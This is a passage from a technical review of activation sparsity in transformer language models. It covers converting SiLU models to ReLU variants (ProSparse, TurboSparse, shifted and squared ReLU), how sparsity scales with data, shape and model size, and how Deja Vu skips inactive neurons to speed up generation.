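| OPT 6.7B, original | 97% | 4.5 | 59.8% |
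| OPT 6.7B, stage 2 | 97% | 2.8 | 58.6% |

The second stage creates zeros in the input vectors of the attention and MLP layers, but barely changes the sparsity of the MLP neurons. Each zero in an input vector makes a column of the layer's weights unnecessary. In Falcon, 56% of the numbers in these vectors became zero. The matrices that multiply these vectors account for about 55% of a model's computation, compared with about 30% for the MLP's output matrix.

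### Shifting the cut-off

Falcon ended up much sparser than Llama after both were switched to ReLU and fine-tuned. Mirzadeh and colleagues traced the difference to the models' pre-activations, which hardly changed during fine-tuning. A relufied model's sparsity is therefore roughly the share of the original model's pre-activations that were already negative. Most of Falcon's were negative, while a considerable part of Llama's were positive. This fits the experiment from scratch, where the distribution took shape gradually over a long training run, and 30 billion tokens of fine-tuning are apparently too few to reshape it.

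If the distribution will not move, one can move the cut-off instead. The shifted ReLU is

ReLU(z − b)

for a constant b that one chooses by looking at the model's pre-activations. About 95% of Llama's lay below 1, so Mirzadeh and colleagues set b = 1. Four neurons with pre-activations of −0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 2 would then output 0, 0, 0 and 1, whereas ReLU would give 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 2. The shift thus also weakens the neurons that stay active. Even so, the converted Llama soon recovered to about the accuracy of the ordinary ReLU version, and it stayed very sparse throughout fine-tuning.

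Other researchers have not obtained such high sparsity with shifted ReLU. *ProSparse* (Song, Han et al., 2024) could not reproduce a figure near 95%, or the finding that sparsity stays level during training. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie et al., 2024) measured 71% in a Llama-2 7B model with shifted ReLU, only slightly above the 67% it found with plain ReLU. Apple used the first generation of Llama, while the later groups used the second, and the ProSparse comparison included a shift of 0.1, a tenth of Apple's. Pre-activations may also drift back across the cut-off in longer training. Either way, the method should not generally be expected to reach 95% sparsity.

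### Whether the activation function matters

Falcon lost 1.6 percentage points of average accuracy in the first stage, and Llama lost 1.3. The losses varied by task. Falcon's score fell from 74.5% to 69.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but did not fall on trivia questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues describe these gaps as small and offer two explanations. Fine-tuning on different text may have lowered the scores regardless of the activation function. The fine-tuning was also short, using only 3% to 5% as many tokens as the trillion on which Llama was trained, so they expected longer fine-tuning to narrow the gap further. They based this expectation on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, and in which architectural details have little influence.

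The argument from scaling laws is weaker than it looks, because even if architecture has little influence, it may still have some. If a ReLU model could catch up with a SiLU model by training for longer, ReLU would be a sensible choice for anyone who expects to run the model many times, since the extra training is only done once. But the two models would have to be equally good after the same training to show that the activation function doesn't matter.

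Mirzadeh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning the same model with each activation function and testing the results on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers. Llama scored 35.1% with SiLU, 35.9% with GELU and just under 35% with ReLU. Falcon scored 26.4%, 27.7% and 27.9% respectively. These differences are small, but the Falcon scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the test could hardly have revealed a difference between those models.

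In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin and colleagues directly compare ReLU with SiLU in a gated model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model without a penalty and a SiLU version on the same 30 billion tokens.

| | SiLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on seven tasks | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| Test loss | 2.240 | 2.255 |
| Non-zero neurons per token, of 5,632 | 5,632 | 911 |

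SiLU was better on both measures of quality. The difference in loss means that the ReLU model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, was about 1.5% higher. Each model was trained only once, so chance could explain some of the difference. But the result is consistent with the losses in Falcon and Llama, and ReLU most likely does reduce quality, by around one percentage point or less, when a model uses it from the start. In exchange, about 84% of the ReLU model's neurons were at zero on an average token, without any penalty on activations.

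Using a smaller model also reduces computation, so Mirzadeh and colleagues compared OPT 6.7B after stage 2, which needs 2.8 billion operations per token, with the unmodified OPT family. The sparse model scored 58.6%. Linear interpolation between the 2.7-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter models suggests that a smaller OPT model needing the same number of operations would score about 56.5%. Conversion therefore lost less accuracy than choosing a smaller model would have for the same number of operations per token. The time saved also depends on the hardware.

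### Adding a penalty: ProSparse

Replacing SiLU with ReLU brought Llama models to 60% to 70% sparsity, but *ProSparse* shows that even this reduced performance in ways that average scores can hide. Song, Han and colleagues compared the original LLaMA2-7B with ReluLLaMA, an existing conversion that only swaps the activation function, and with their own version.

| Test | LLaMA2-7B | ReluLLaMA-7B | ProSparse-7B |
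|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at zero | not applicable | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| Writing code | 16.4% | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 69.6% | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 61.9% | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.0% | 5.8% | 12.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 44.5% | 38.6% | 45.5% |
| Average of all seven categories | 38.0% | 37.6% | 38.5% |

ReluLLaMA's average score is almost the same as the original model's, but only because a large gain in reading comprehension offsets a large drop on exam questions and a drop of more than half in mathematics. A single average is therefore weak evidence that a relufied model has recovered.

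ProSparse starts with the same swap. It then adds an L1 penalty on each neuron's value after the gate and the second reading have been multiplied together. The penalty begins small and rises in stages along smooth curves, which gives the model time to adapt. Finally, the method raises the cut-off to a small positive threshold t:

output = z if z ≥ t, otherwise 0

Unlike the shifted ReLU, this step leaves activations above the threshold unchanged. It contributed little in the 7B model, where sparsity had already reached 88.1%.

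Increasing the penalty gradually matters more. With a constant penalty of 0.1 and the same number of training tokens, the model became about as sparse, at 88.6%, but its average score was only 36.3%. Training length also matters, since ProSparse still trailed conversions without a penalty after 34.6 billion tokens and matched them after 89.1 billion.

For the 7B model, Song, Han and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the final sparsity to λ, the strength of the penalty in the last stage:

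sparsity (%) ≈ 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 λ^0.30)

The fitted curve gives about 79% sparsity at λ = 0.01, 86% at 0.1 and 94% at 1, so each tenfold increase in this range adds about eight percentage points. At λ = 0 it gives 67%, which happens to match ReluLLaMA, but the fit is most reliable for penalties of 0.01 or more.

LLaMA2-13B and MiniCPM-1B also reached about 88% sparsity, with average scores slightly above those of the original models. The improvement should not be credited to sparsity, because the additional training included instruction data that the original LLaMA2 had not seen, and a SiLU model given the same training might have improved more.

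### ReLU on both branches: TurboSparse

Song, Xie and colleagues looked for the cause of the limit in the gate itself. With ReLU only in the gate, a neuron computes

ReLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are the neuron's two input vectors. The product is zero when g · x is zero or negative. A negative u · x only changes its sign. They found that conversion had left the distribution of these second readings unchanged, with a large number of them below zero. Their solution, dReLU, applies ReLU to both:

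ReLU(g · x) × ReLU(u · x)

With a second ReLU, the neuron outputs zero whenever either factor is negative. As an illustration, if each factor were negative on two thirds of tokens, independently of the other, both would be positive on only one ninth of tokens, and adding the second ReLU would raise sparsity from 67% to 89%.

A dReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the residual stream, whereas a gated neuron with one ReLU can also subtract it when u · x is negative. To test whether this limitation hurts performance, Song, Xie and colleagues trained a SwiGLU model and a dReLU model, each with 300 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens. The SwiGLU model had marginally lower training loss (3.146 against 3.154), while the dReLU model had marginally lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better). They then set a growing share of the smallest values in each layer to zero and measured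 perplexity again.

| Share of values set to zero | dReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.45 | 28.48 |
| 50% | 28.45 | 28.62 |
| 80% | 28.45 | 36.28 |
| 85% | 28.65 | 48.55 |
| 90% | 29.19 | 112.36 |

At this scale, dReLU barely reduced performance and made the model far more tolerant of sparsity. However, the training run was very short, at five billion tokens, and small differences could grow or shrink in a longer one.

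The researchers next converted two large SwiGLU models, Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-47B, and trained them on 150 billion more tokens. In the converted Mistral, 90% of neurons output zero on an average token. In Mixtral, 85% output zero inside each expert. Because the router sends each token to two of the eight experts, under 4% of the neurons in each MLP layer were active.

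Both converted models scored higher than the originals on a standard set of six benchmarks, Mistral by about two points. Nearly all of Mistral's gain came from school mathematics, where its score rose from 40.2% to 50.8%, and the training data included a collection of mathematical word problems. Without that benchmark, Mistral's average was 66.1% before conversion and 66.2% after. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 79.2% to 76.2%. The overall result is better described as parity than as improvement, though that is still impressive for a model with nine tenths of its neurons off. Song, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some deficiencies remained after training on 150 billion tokens.

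The 90% figure also covers only the MLP neurons. The converted Mistral uses 2.5 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, about 36%, because the attention layers remain dense. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* criticizes TurboSparse and similar methods on this point.

Researchers working on fast inference still test their methods on these converted models. *SVDP* (2026), which predicts the neurons a token will need, reports results for ProSparse and TurboSparse models. It warns that applying the method directly to a SiLU model can substantially reduce accuracy when the model writes long answers.

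### Keeping the positive half of SiLU

ReLU differs from SiLU on both sides of zero. At a pre-activation of 1, SiLU gives 0.73 and ReLU gives 1, so relufication changes the output of every active neuron as well as setting the inactive ones to zero. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, avoid changing the active neurons' outputs by using R-S+, a function that is zero for negative inputs and identical to SiLU for positive ones.

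In tests, relufication levelled off below 80% sparsity, while combining R-S+ with a self-adjusting L1 penalty reached 90%. The user chooses a target sparsity, and after every training step the penalty grows by 3% if the model is below the target and shrinks by about the same amount if it is above.

Lomeli and colleagues also used a control that the Apple conversions lacked. They trained a SiLU baseline from the same checkpoint for the same number of tokens, so extra training cannot explain the difference. In a version that also has a gate matrix that takes less compute, 90% sparsity raised the loss by 0.93% relative to this baseline. Like the comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, this suggests that exact zeros slightly raise the loss.

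### Squared ReLU

All these conversions start from a model trained with a smooth function. Training with squared ReLU instead produces zero activations from the beginning. Squaring also shrinks weak activations relative to strong ones. For example, activations of 0.1 and 3 differ by a factor of 30, but their squares differ by a factor of 900. More of the non-zero neurons should therefore be safe to ignore.

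Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models of the same size, with the same recipe, using ReLU, squared ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. They again judged each neuron by the length of the vector it adds to the output, and set the cut-off by measuring the error from dropping all the weaker neurons at once:

error = length of the dropped neurons' summed output ÷ length of the layer's whole output

The error is about 0.2 for the weakest 70% of neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, which can be left out with little effect on the model. Among the models trained in the study, those with squared ReLU and ReGLU performed comparably to those with SwiGLU, and squared ReLU gave the best balance of sparsity and performance. The squared ReLU model lost less than 0.1% of its performance with close to 90% of its neurons inactive.

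Squared ReLU also works inside a gate. *Q-Sparse* (2024) multiplies the squared ReLU of the gate by the up projection and adds a top-k rule to make the model sparser. Shvetsov and colleagues compare several activation functions, including one that outputs the same values as ReLU but uses the slope of a smooth curve to calculate gradients. A neuron can then output an exact zero and still receive a gradient that might reactivate it.

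Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity in two models that use squared ReLU. In the small transformer, the share of activations that were zero rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H 8B, which combines MLP layers with attention and another kind of sequence layer called Mamba, the share averaged 92.7%. It hardly varied with the text, and was 91.8% in the least sparse of 256 batches.

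## How sparsity changes with data, shape and model size

In most current language models, MLP activations are almost never exactly zero, so comparing these models with ReLU models requires a measure of sparsity that works for both. Luo et al. and Szatkowski et al. each devised one and applied it to many models. Luo et al. trained their own models, with up to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that size hardly affects sparsity. Szatkowski et al. tested already trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones are generally sparser, as Li et al. had found for T5.

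### Skipping neurons until perplexity rises by 1%

Luo and colleagues measure error as Zhang and colleagues do, by dividing the length of the skipped neurons' summed output by the length of the layer's whole output. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose output vectors are at right angles to each other and have lengths of 3, 4, 0.3 and 0.4. The whole output has a length of about 5.02, and the two small vectors add up to one of length 0.5. Skipping the two neurons that produce them, half of the layer, therefore causes an error of about 10%. If the two small vectors pointed in opposite directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the error would be about 2%.

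Each layer needs its own cut-off. In LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that the average length of a neuron's output grows from layer to layer, so a single cut-off would skip too many neurons in the early layers and too few in the later ones. Luo and colleagues instead allow the same relative error in every layer. They choose that error by trial:

1. Pick an error, such as 10%.
2. In each layer, skip the weakest neurons up to that error.
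3. Measure the model's perplexity on held-out text.
4. Raise or lower the error and repeat until perplexity is 1% higher than with all neurons running.

The activation ratio is the share of neurons that still run at that point. At the same sparsity, this method gave lower perplexity than keeping a fixed number of neurons in every layer or using one cut-off for the whole model.

Allowing a 1% rise in perplexity, which adds about 0.01 to the loss, lowered average scores by 0.16 percentage points on commonsense questions and 0.30 on reading comprehension. Allowing a 10% rise lowered them by 0.45 and 3.64 points. Commonsense scores are evidently a poor way to detect neurons that matter for other tasks.

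### Opposite trends with more data

Luo and colleagues trained gated models in five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU. They measured the activation ratio at successive checkpoints and fitted a curve to each run. For ReLU, the ratio falls as the model sees more data:

A(D) = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

For SiLU, it rises:

A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

Here D is the number of training tokens in billions, and A₀ is the limit that the ratio approaches with unlimited data. The constants b, c and α come from the fit, and c and α are positive. The fitted curves for the models with 0.8 billion parameters give these activation ratios:

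| Training tokens | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.0% | 32.6% |
| 100 billion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| 400 billion | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| Limit | 7.2% | 38.3% |

The SiLU model has nearly settled by 100 billion tokens, but the ReLU model has not. At every point, the SiLU model needs several times as many neurons as the ReLU model.

The ReLU curve covers only the end of the fall from 50%. Luo and colleagues left the warm-up phase out of the fit, and the 0.8-billion-parameter curve starts at about 10%. The models' curves have the same shape, but their fitted constants differ greatly, with α ranging from 0.10 to 1.53 for ReLU, so one model's constants do not predict another's. Luo and colleagues suggest fitting the curve early in a training run to estimate that run's final sparsity.

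They tuned the permitted error on the last five checkpoints together and applied it to the whole run, because sparsity fluctuates a lot early in training. Only the figures for the end of training therefore correspond to a 1% rise in perplexity. Tuning the error separately for each checkpoint could change the slopes, but using a shared tolerance seems unlikely to explain why the two functions move in opposite directions.

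The trends may be opposite because a ReLU neuron gets no gradient from tokens on which it is off, while a SiLU neuron almost always gets some. Longer training would then give the model more chance to learn to use SiLU's small outputs, though neither study tests this explanation.

ReLU's greater sparsity did not clearly reduce quality. Averaged over the five sizes, the ReLU models scored 54.6% on commonsense questions, compared with 54.9% for the SiLU models, and 42.2% on reading comprehension, compared with 41.6%. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so they do not rule out the slight advantage for SiLU that other comparisons found.

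Sparsity also took much longer to settle than the loss. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons keep specialising after the model's predictions have almost stopped improving.

### Deep and narrow models are sparser

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of shape by training 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with nine width-to-depth ratios. This ratio is the length of each token's vector divided by the number of layers, so a model with vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers has a ratio of 64.

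The limiting activation ratio rose linearly with the width-to-depth ratio up to about 114, so deeper and narrower models were sparser in this range. Above 114, the activation ratio fluctuated around 8%. The trend below 114 agrees with Li and colleagues' tentative finding that deeper T5 models are sparser.

Performance limits how far a designer can lower the width-to-depth ratio to gain sparsity. Loss was lowest at ratios between 74 and 282 and considerably higher in the narrowest models, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the instability of training very deep transformers. They recommend the smallest ratio in that range. Moving from 114 to 74 would then make the model sparser with little or no drop in quality. However, models with many layers train more slowly, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge their analysis leaves out.

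### Little effect of size up to 2.4 billion parameters

Luo and colleagues kept the shape nearly constant when they compared model sizes. The width-to-depth ratio stayed between 48 and 56, and every MLP layer had 2.5 times as many neurons as the token's vector had dimensions. The limits in this table are theirs, and the figures for 100 billion tokens follow from their fitted curves.

| Parameters | ReLU, 100 billion tokens | ReLU, limit | SiLU, 100 billion tokens | SiLU, limit |
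|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.7% | 6.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 7.2% | 6.7% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 7.4% | 6.9% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 8.5% | 7.2% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 9.2% | 7.8% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 9.1% | 6.5% | not trained | not trained |

From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU limit rises by 1.7 percentage points, which means about a quarter more active neurons, while the SiLU limit falls by 2.7 points. The ReLU limit did not keep rising in the 2.4-billion-parameter model, which Luo and colleagues trained on nearly 800 billion tokens to check their findings. Its limit was 6.48%, near the bottom of the ReLU range.

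At 100 billion tokens, the larger ReLU models are clearly denser than the smallest one because smaller models converge faster, leaving the larger ones further from their limits. Comparing all six models only at this point could misleadingly suggest that size makes ReLU models less sparse.

The distribution of neurons' activation frequencies also looked similar across model sizes on four kinds of training text, although the first and last layers differed. Most of the 71,549 vocabulary tokens examined activated about the same share of neurons in small and large models.

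Luo and colleagues use this to suggest why larger models need more training to settle. They assume that neurons specialise into groups, and that each group takes up the same share of the layer at any size. A larger layer can then form its groups in far more ways. For example, there are 6 ways to choose two neurons out of four, but 70 ways to choose four out of eight.

The argument is suggestive at best. Training does not search through groupings one at a time, and many groupings are equivalent, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. The claim that size matters little, which rests on the similar distributions, is better supported than the claim that large models settle slowly because they have more possible groupings.

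### Keeping a fixed share of the total

Szatkowski and colleagues wanted a rule they could apply to any finished model without retraining it or choosing cut-offs on sample text. Their top-p rule sorts the values in a layer by absolute size, keeps the largest until they account for at least a fraction p of the layer's total absolute value, and sets the rest to zero.

The five SiLU values in the background example were 1.76, −0.19, −0.14, 0.17 and −0.28. Their absolute values add up to 2.54, so p = 0.8 requires a sum of at least 2.03. The largest value, 1.76, is not enough alone, but adding the absolute value of −0.28 brings the sum to 2.04. The rule keeps these two values, as the cut-off of 0.2 did, and drops the other three. One of the dropped values, 0.17, comes from a neuron that ReLU would have kept active.

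The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, here averaged over nine tasks. It is found by applying the same p in every layer, recording the resulting sparsity and testing the model's accuracy, then repeating this for a range of p.

The exact form of the rule made little difference. Keeping a fixed number of values gave very similar results, as did squaring the values or taking their square roots before adding them up, but keeping every value above a fixed fraction of the largest one sometimes did worse.

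Extremely large values can distort the rule. If one value is 1,000 and 999 others are each 1, the first accounts for half the total, so p = 0.5 keeps only that value. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that the gates of the largest Gemma 3 model contain such outliers. Some of its layers were sparse even at p = 1 because the small values were lost to rounding.

The next table gives their figures for MLP neuron values (the gate multiplied by the second reading). The last column, calculated from their figures, shows roughly how many neurons per layer the pretrained model still needs for a token.

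| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned | Neurons still needed, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% | 4,600 |
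| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% | 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 52.9% | 4,400 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 69.4% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% | 9,500 |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with size in the Gemma and Llama families. It varies irregularly in the Qwen family, where the pretrained 3B model has a higher critical sparsity than the 32B one. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen's inconsistent width-to-depth ratios. The ratio is about 57 for the 3B model and 128 for the 7B model, so the 3B model's greater sparsity fits Luo and colleagues' finding that deeper, narrower models are sparser. Shape cannot be the whole explanation, since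 the 0.5B model has the lowest ratio in the family, about 37, and also the lowest critical sparsity.

### Differences within a layer

Szatkowski and colleagues also applied the rule separately to the gate, the second reading and the layer's input, which is the token's vector. In every pretrained model, the neurons' final values tolerated the most sparsity. In Gemma 3 27B, they tolerated 74%, compared with 53% for the gate, 51% for the input and 42% for the second reading.

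Small final values are safer to drop than small gates because each final value is a gate multiplied by a second reading. If two neurons have gates of 1 and 0.2 and second readings of 1 and 0.2, the smaller gate makes up 17% of the gates' total, but the smaller product, 0.04, makes up only 4% of the products' total.

The second reading tolerated more sparsity than the gate in 11 of the 13 pretrained models, even though only the gate has an activation function. The input tolerated more than the gate in ten. A small gate value can still matter if the neuron's second reading is large. The sparsity of these models therefore seems to come more from the combination of the two factors than from the flat part of SiLU or GELU. Which of these values a method examines also affects its speed, because some are available earlier in the computation than others.

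### Differences between tasks and kinds of training

Critical sparsity varied widely between tasks. Models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where their accuracy was high, though there were many exceptions. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that a cut-off chosen on one body of text may not suit another. Luo and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of text as a limitation of their own measure.

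Some of this variation may be noise from the 99% criterion. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, and a model that solves fewer than 100 of them falls below the 99% threshold if it fails one more. Averages over many tasks are more reliable than results from a single small task.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the larger Gemma and Llama models more tolerant of sparsity, by 9 to 10 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 27B and for Llama 3.1 8B. But four of the six Qwen models became less tolerant, and the 3B model lost 11 points. The Qwen results therefore do not support Szatkowski and colleagues' description of the differences as consistent across architectures. Later training seems able to change sparsity substantially in either direction.

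They also compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which writes out long reasoning before it answers. With activations removed, the reasoning version declined slightly less on school mathematics, and moderate sparsity improved its answers on a test of common misconceptions. It declined faster on exam questions, partly because sparsity made its reasoning longer and it reached the length limit before answering. Tests without written reasoning would not detect this effect.

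In mixture-of-experts models, neurons inside the experts were also sparse. Individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, differed considerably in how much sparsity they tolerated, but the average across experts was almost the same for every task, unlike in the dense models. OLMoE-7B-A1B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, tolerated less sparsity.

The same study was the first to examine a diffusion language model, LLaDA-8B, which starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over many steps instead of generating one token after another. LLaDA-8B has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B. Its critical sparsity averaged 68.1% over ten tasks, ranging from 50.8% on WinoGrande to 83.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model trained to recover text from a noisy version can better tolerate the noise that skipping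 neurons adds.

LLaDA's much higher average is not directly comparable with the 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. On three tasks used for both models, LLaDA was only slightly sparser. The comparison is therefore good evidence that sparsity does not depend on generating text from left to right, but only weak evidence that diffusion increases it. The set of active neurons also changed gradually but substantially over the diffusion steps, so the neurons needed at the start are a poor guide to those needed later.

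### Why the studies disagree about size

The three sets of experiments compared different things:

| | Li and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Szatkowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | ReLU, no gate | ReLU or SiLU, gated | SiLU or GELU, gated |
| Inactive neurons | Exact zeros | Weak outputs, up to a 1% rise in perplexity | Small values, up to a 1% loss of accuracy |
| Held fixed | Everything except depth or MLP width, in the controlled tests | Proportions and training recipe | Only the measuring method |
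| Training length | About 13 billion tokens in most runs | Unlimited data, by extrapolation | Trillions of tokens |
| Share active in larger models | Lower | About the same | Generally lower |

Differences in shape can explain much of the disagreement over ReLU models. In their width experiment, Li and colleagues widened only the MLP layers of T5. The standard T5 models also grew this way between the two largest versions, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The number of neurons per layer rose fourfold, from 16,384 to 65,536, about as much as the number of parameters. Luo and colleagues instead enlarged the token's vector along with the MLP. It is quite possible that adding neurons to an otherwise unchanged model lowers the share in use, while enlarging everything in proportion does not.

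Differences in training length do not explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained their models for equal numbers of steps, and the curves of Luo and colleagues imply that larger ReLU models are denser at equal numbers of tokens, the opposite of the T5 result. Other differences, such as gating and the treatment of weak non-zero outputs, could contribute. The larger of the two squared-ReLU models that Zhu and colleagues measured is sparser, which fits the T5 pattern, but the models' architectures differ too much to isolate the effect of size.

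For SiLU models, the studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Luo and colleagues found that sparsity rose slightly, by 2.7 points, between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters. Szatkowski and colleagues found that it rose by 4 points between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. The large increases, as in Gemma, are mostly in models larger than those Luo and colleagues trained. Both sets of results would fit a trend that is weak at small sizes and stronger at large ones.

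The large increases may be partly due to how Szatkowski and colleagues measure damage. Skipping neurons changes the answer to a multiple-choice question only if another option becomes more probable than the model's first choice. If larger models give their first choice a wider lead, they can tolerate more error before accuracy falls, even if just as many neurons contribute to their predictions. Perplexity also reflects changes in probability that are too small to change the answer. In Luo and colleagues' tests, for example, commonsense scores barely moved when perplexity rose by 10%.

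One of their measurements avoids the problem because it doesn't involve skipping neurons or testing accuracy. The effective rank of a layer's activations is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It is 4 if four directions contribute equally and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Effective rank as a share of layer width fell with model size in both the Gemma and the Llama models, so larger models seem to use their layers more selectively. But effective rank is not a count of active neurons. The gates had about the same effective rank as the neurons' final values, though they tolerated much less sparsity.

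Models within these families also differ in more than size. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 27B model on 14 trillion. This difference probably has little effect on sparsity, since the SiLU curves of Luo and colleagues come within about one percentage point of their limits by 100 billion tokens. That assumes the curves also hold for Gemma's GELU gates and for far longer training.

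The Llama trend is less certain. According to the model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning and then trained them to match the predictions of larger Llama models. Pruning usually removes the parts that contribute least, so these two models may tolerate less sparsity because Meta had already removed some of those parts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, more than any of the Gemma models. Qwen2.5 has the least regular trend of the three families.

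Even where the share of active neurons falls with model size, the number usually does not. Gemma 3 27B can skip about three quarters of its neurons and the 1B model only half, but the 27B model still needs about 5,600 neurons per layer, compared with 3,400 for the 1B model. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they widened T5. An activation penalty can make the number fall as models grow, at least at small scale. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that, with a penalty of fixed strength, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 to 24 as models grew from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

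## Skipping inactive neurons to speed up text generation

When a language model generates text, its hardware spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic with them. Skipping a neuron therefore saves the most time if the hardware never fetches that neuron's weights. This means the system must identify which neurons a token needs before computing them, and doing so must take less time than the skipping saves.

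### Reading weights takes longer than using them

A model processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. While processing the prompt, the GPU uses each weight it reads from memory for every prompt token. During generation, it has to read the weights again for each new token.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, calculated the difference for OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

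| | Operations | Data read | Time for arithmetic | Time for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a 128-token prompt | 44.6 trillion | 330 GB | 18 ms | 21 ms |
| Generating 128 tokens | 44.6 trillion | 41,000 GB | 18 ms | 2,600 ms |

Both tasks need the same amount of arithmetic, but during generation, reading the data takes about 145 times as long as computing with it.

In this model, a token's vector has 12,288 numbers, and each MLP layer has four times as many neurons, 49,152. The layer's two matrices therefore hold

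2 × 12,288 × 49,152 ≈ 1.2 billion weights

At 16 bits per weight, that is 2.4 GB, which the eight GPUs together can read in about 0.14 ms. If only 5% of the neurons are active, their weights take up 0.12 GB, and reading them would take about 0.007 ms.

The whole model speeds up far less than twentyfold because the MLP layers take only part of the running time. Generating one token took about 40 ms, of which the MLP layers took 19 ms, attention 13 ms, communication between the GPUs 6 ms and everything else 2 ms. Even if the MLP layers took no time, the remaining work would take 21 ms, so the model would be only 1.9 times as fast. Deja Vu therefore also skips attention heads, the units that run in parallel within an attention layer.

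### Deja Vu: predicting which neurons a token needs

Few current models resemble the ungated ReLU models for which Liu, Wang and colleagues designed Deja Vu, but later systems still build on its methods. The project began with a test of whether a token really needs only a few neurons. The test runs each input through the model twice:

1. Run the full model and record which neurons and attention heads produce large outputs for this input.
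2. Run the same input again with only the recorded neurons and heads.

In OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters, the two runs gave similar predictions even when the second left out up to 95% of the MLP neurons and 80% of the attention heads, or about 85% of all parameters. The figure for neurons is unsurprising, since nearly all of OPT's MLP activations are exactly zero.

In another version of the test, Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the neurons based on the token's original vector, before any layer had added information from the surrounding text. Accuracy fell even when they skipped only half of the model. Which neurons matter for a word evidently depends on its context as well as the word itself.

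The test saves no time, because its first run computes everything. To save time, a system has to find the neurons whose keys have a large dot product with the input, without calculating every dot product. Li and colleagues had proposed an approximate search for this. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried two standard search methods on OPT-175B. One took over 10 ms and the other over 4 ms, while computing the whole MLP layer takes about 0.2 ms.

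They turned to small neural networks, which GPUs run quickly. For each MLP layer, they trained a two-layer network to predict from a token's vector which neurons will have large outputs. They collected training examples by running the ordinary model on 500 samples of web text. The model's own weights stayed the same.

Even a fast predictor causes a delay if the layer has to wait for its output. Deja Vu therefore makes each prediction from the token's vector at an earlier point in the model, while the layers in between are still running. This is possible because the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer. In OPT-175B, the cosine similarity between the vectors at consecutive layers is around 0.99 from the second layer onwards, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

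The similarity is so high because each layer adds a vector F(x) that is much shorter than x and nearly at right angles to it. If F(x) is exactly at right angles to x and has a seventh of its length, then

cosine similarity = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1/7)²) ≈ 0.99

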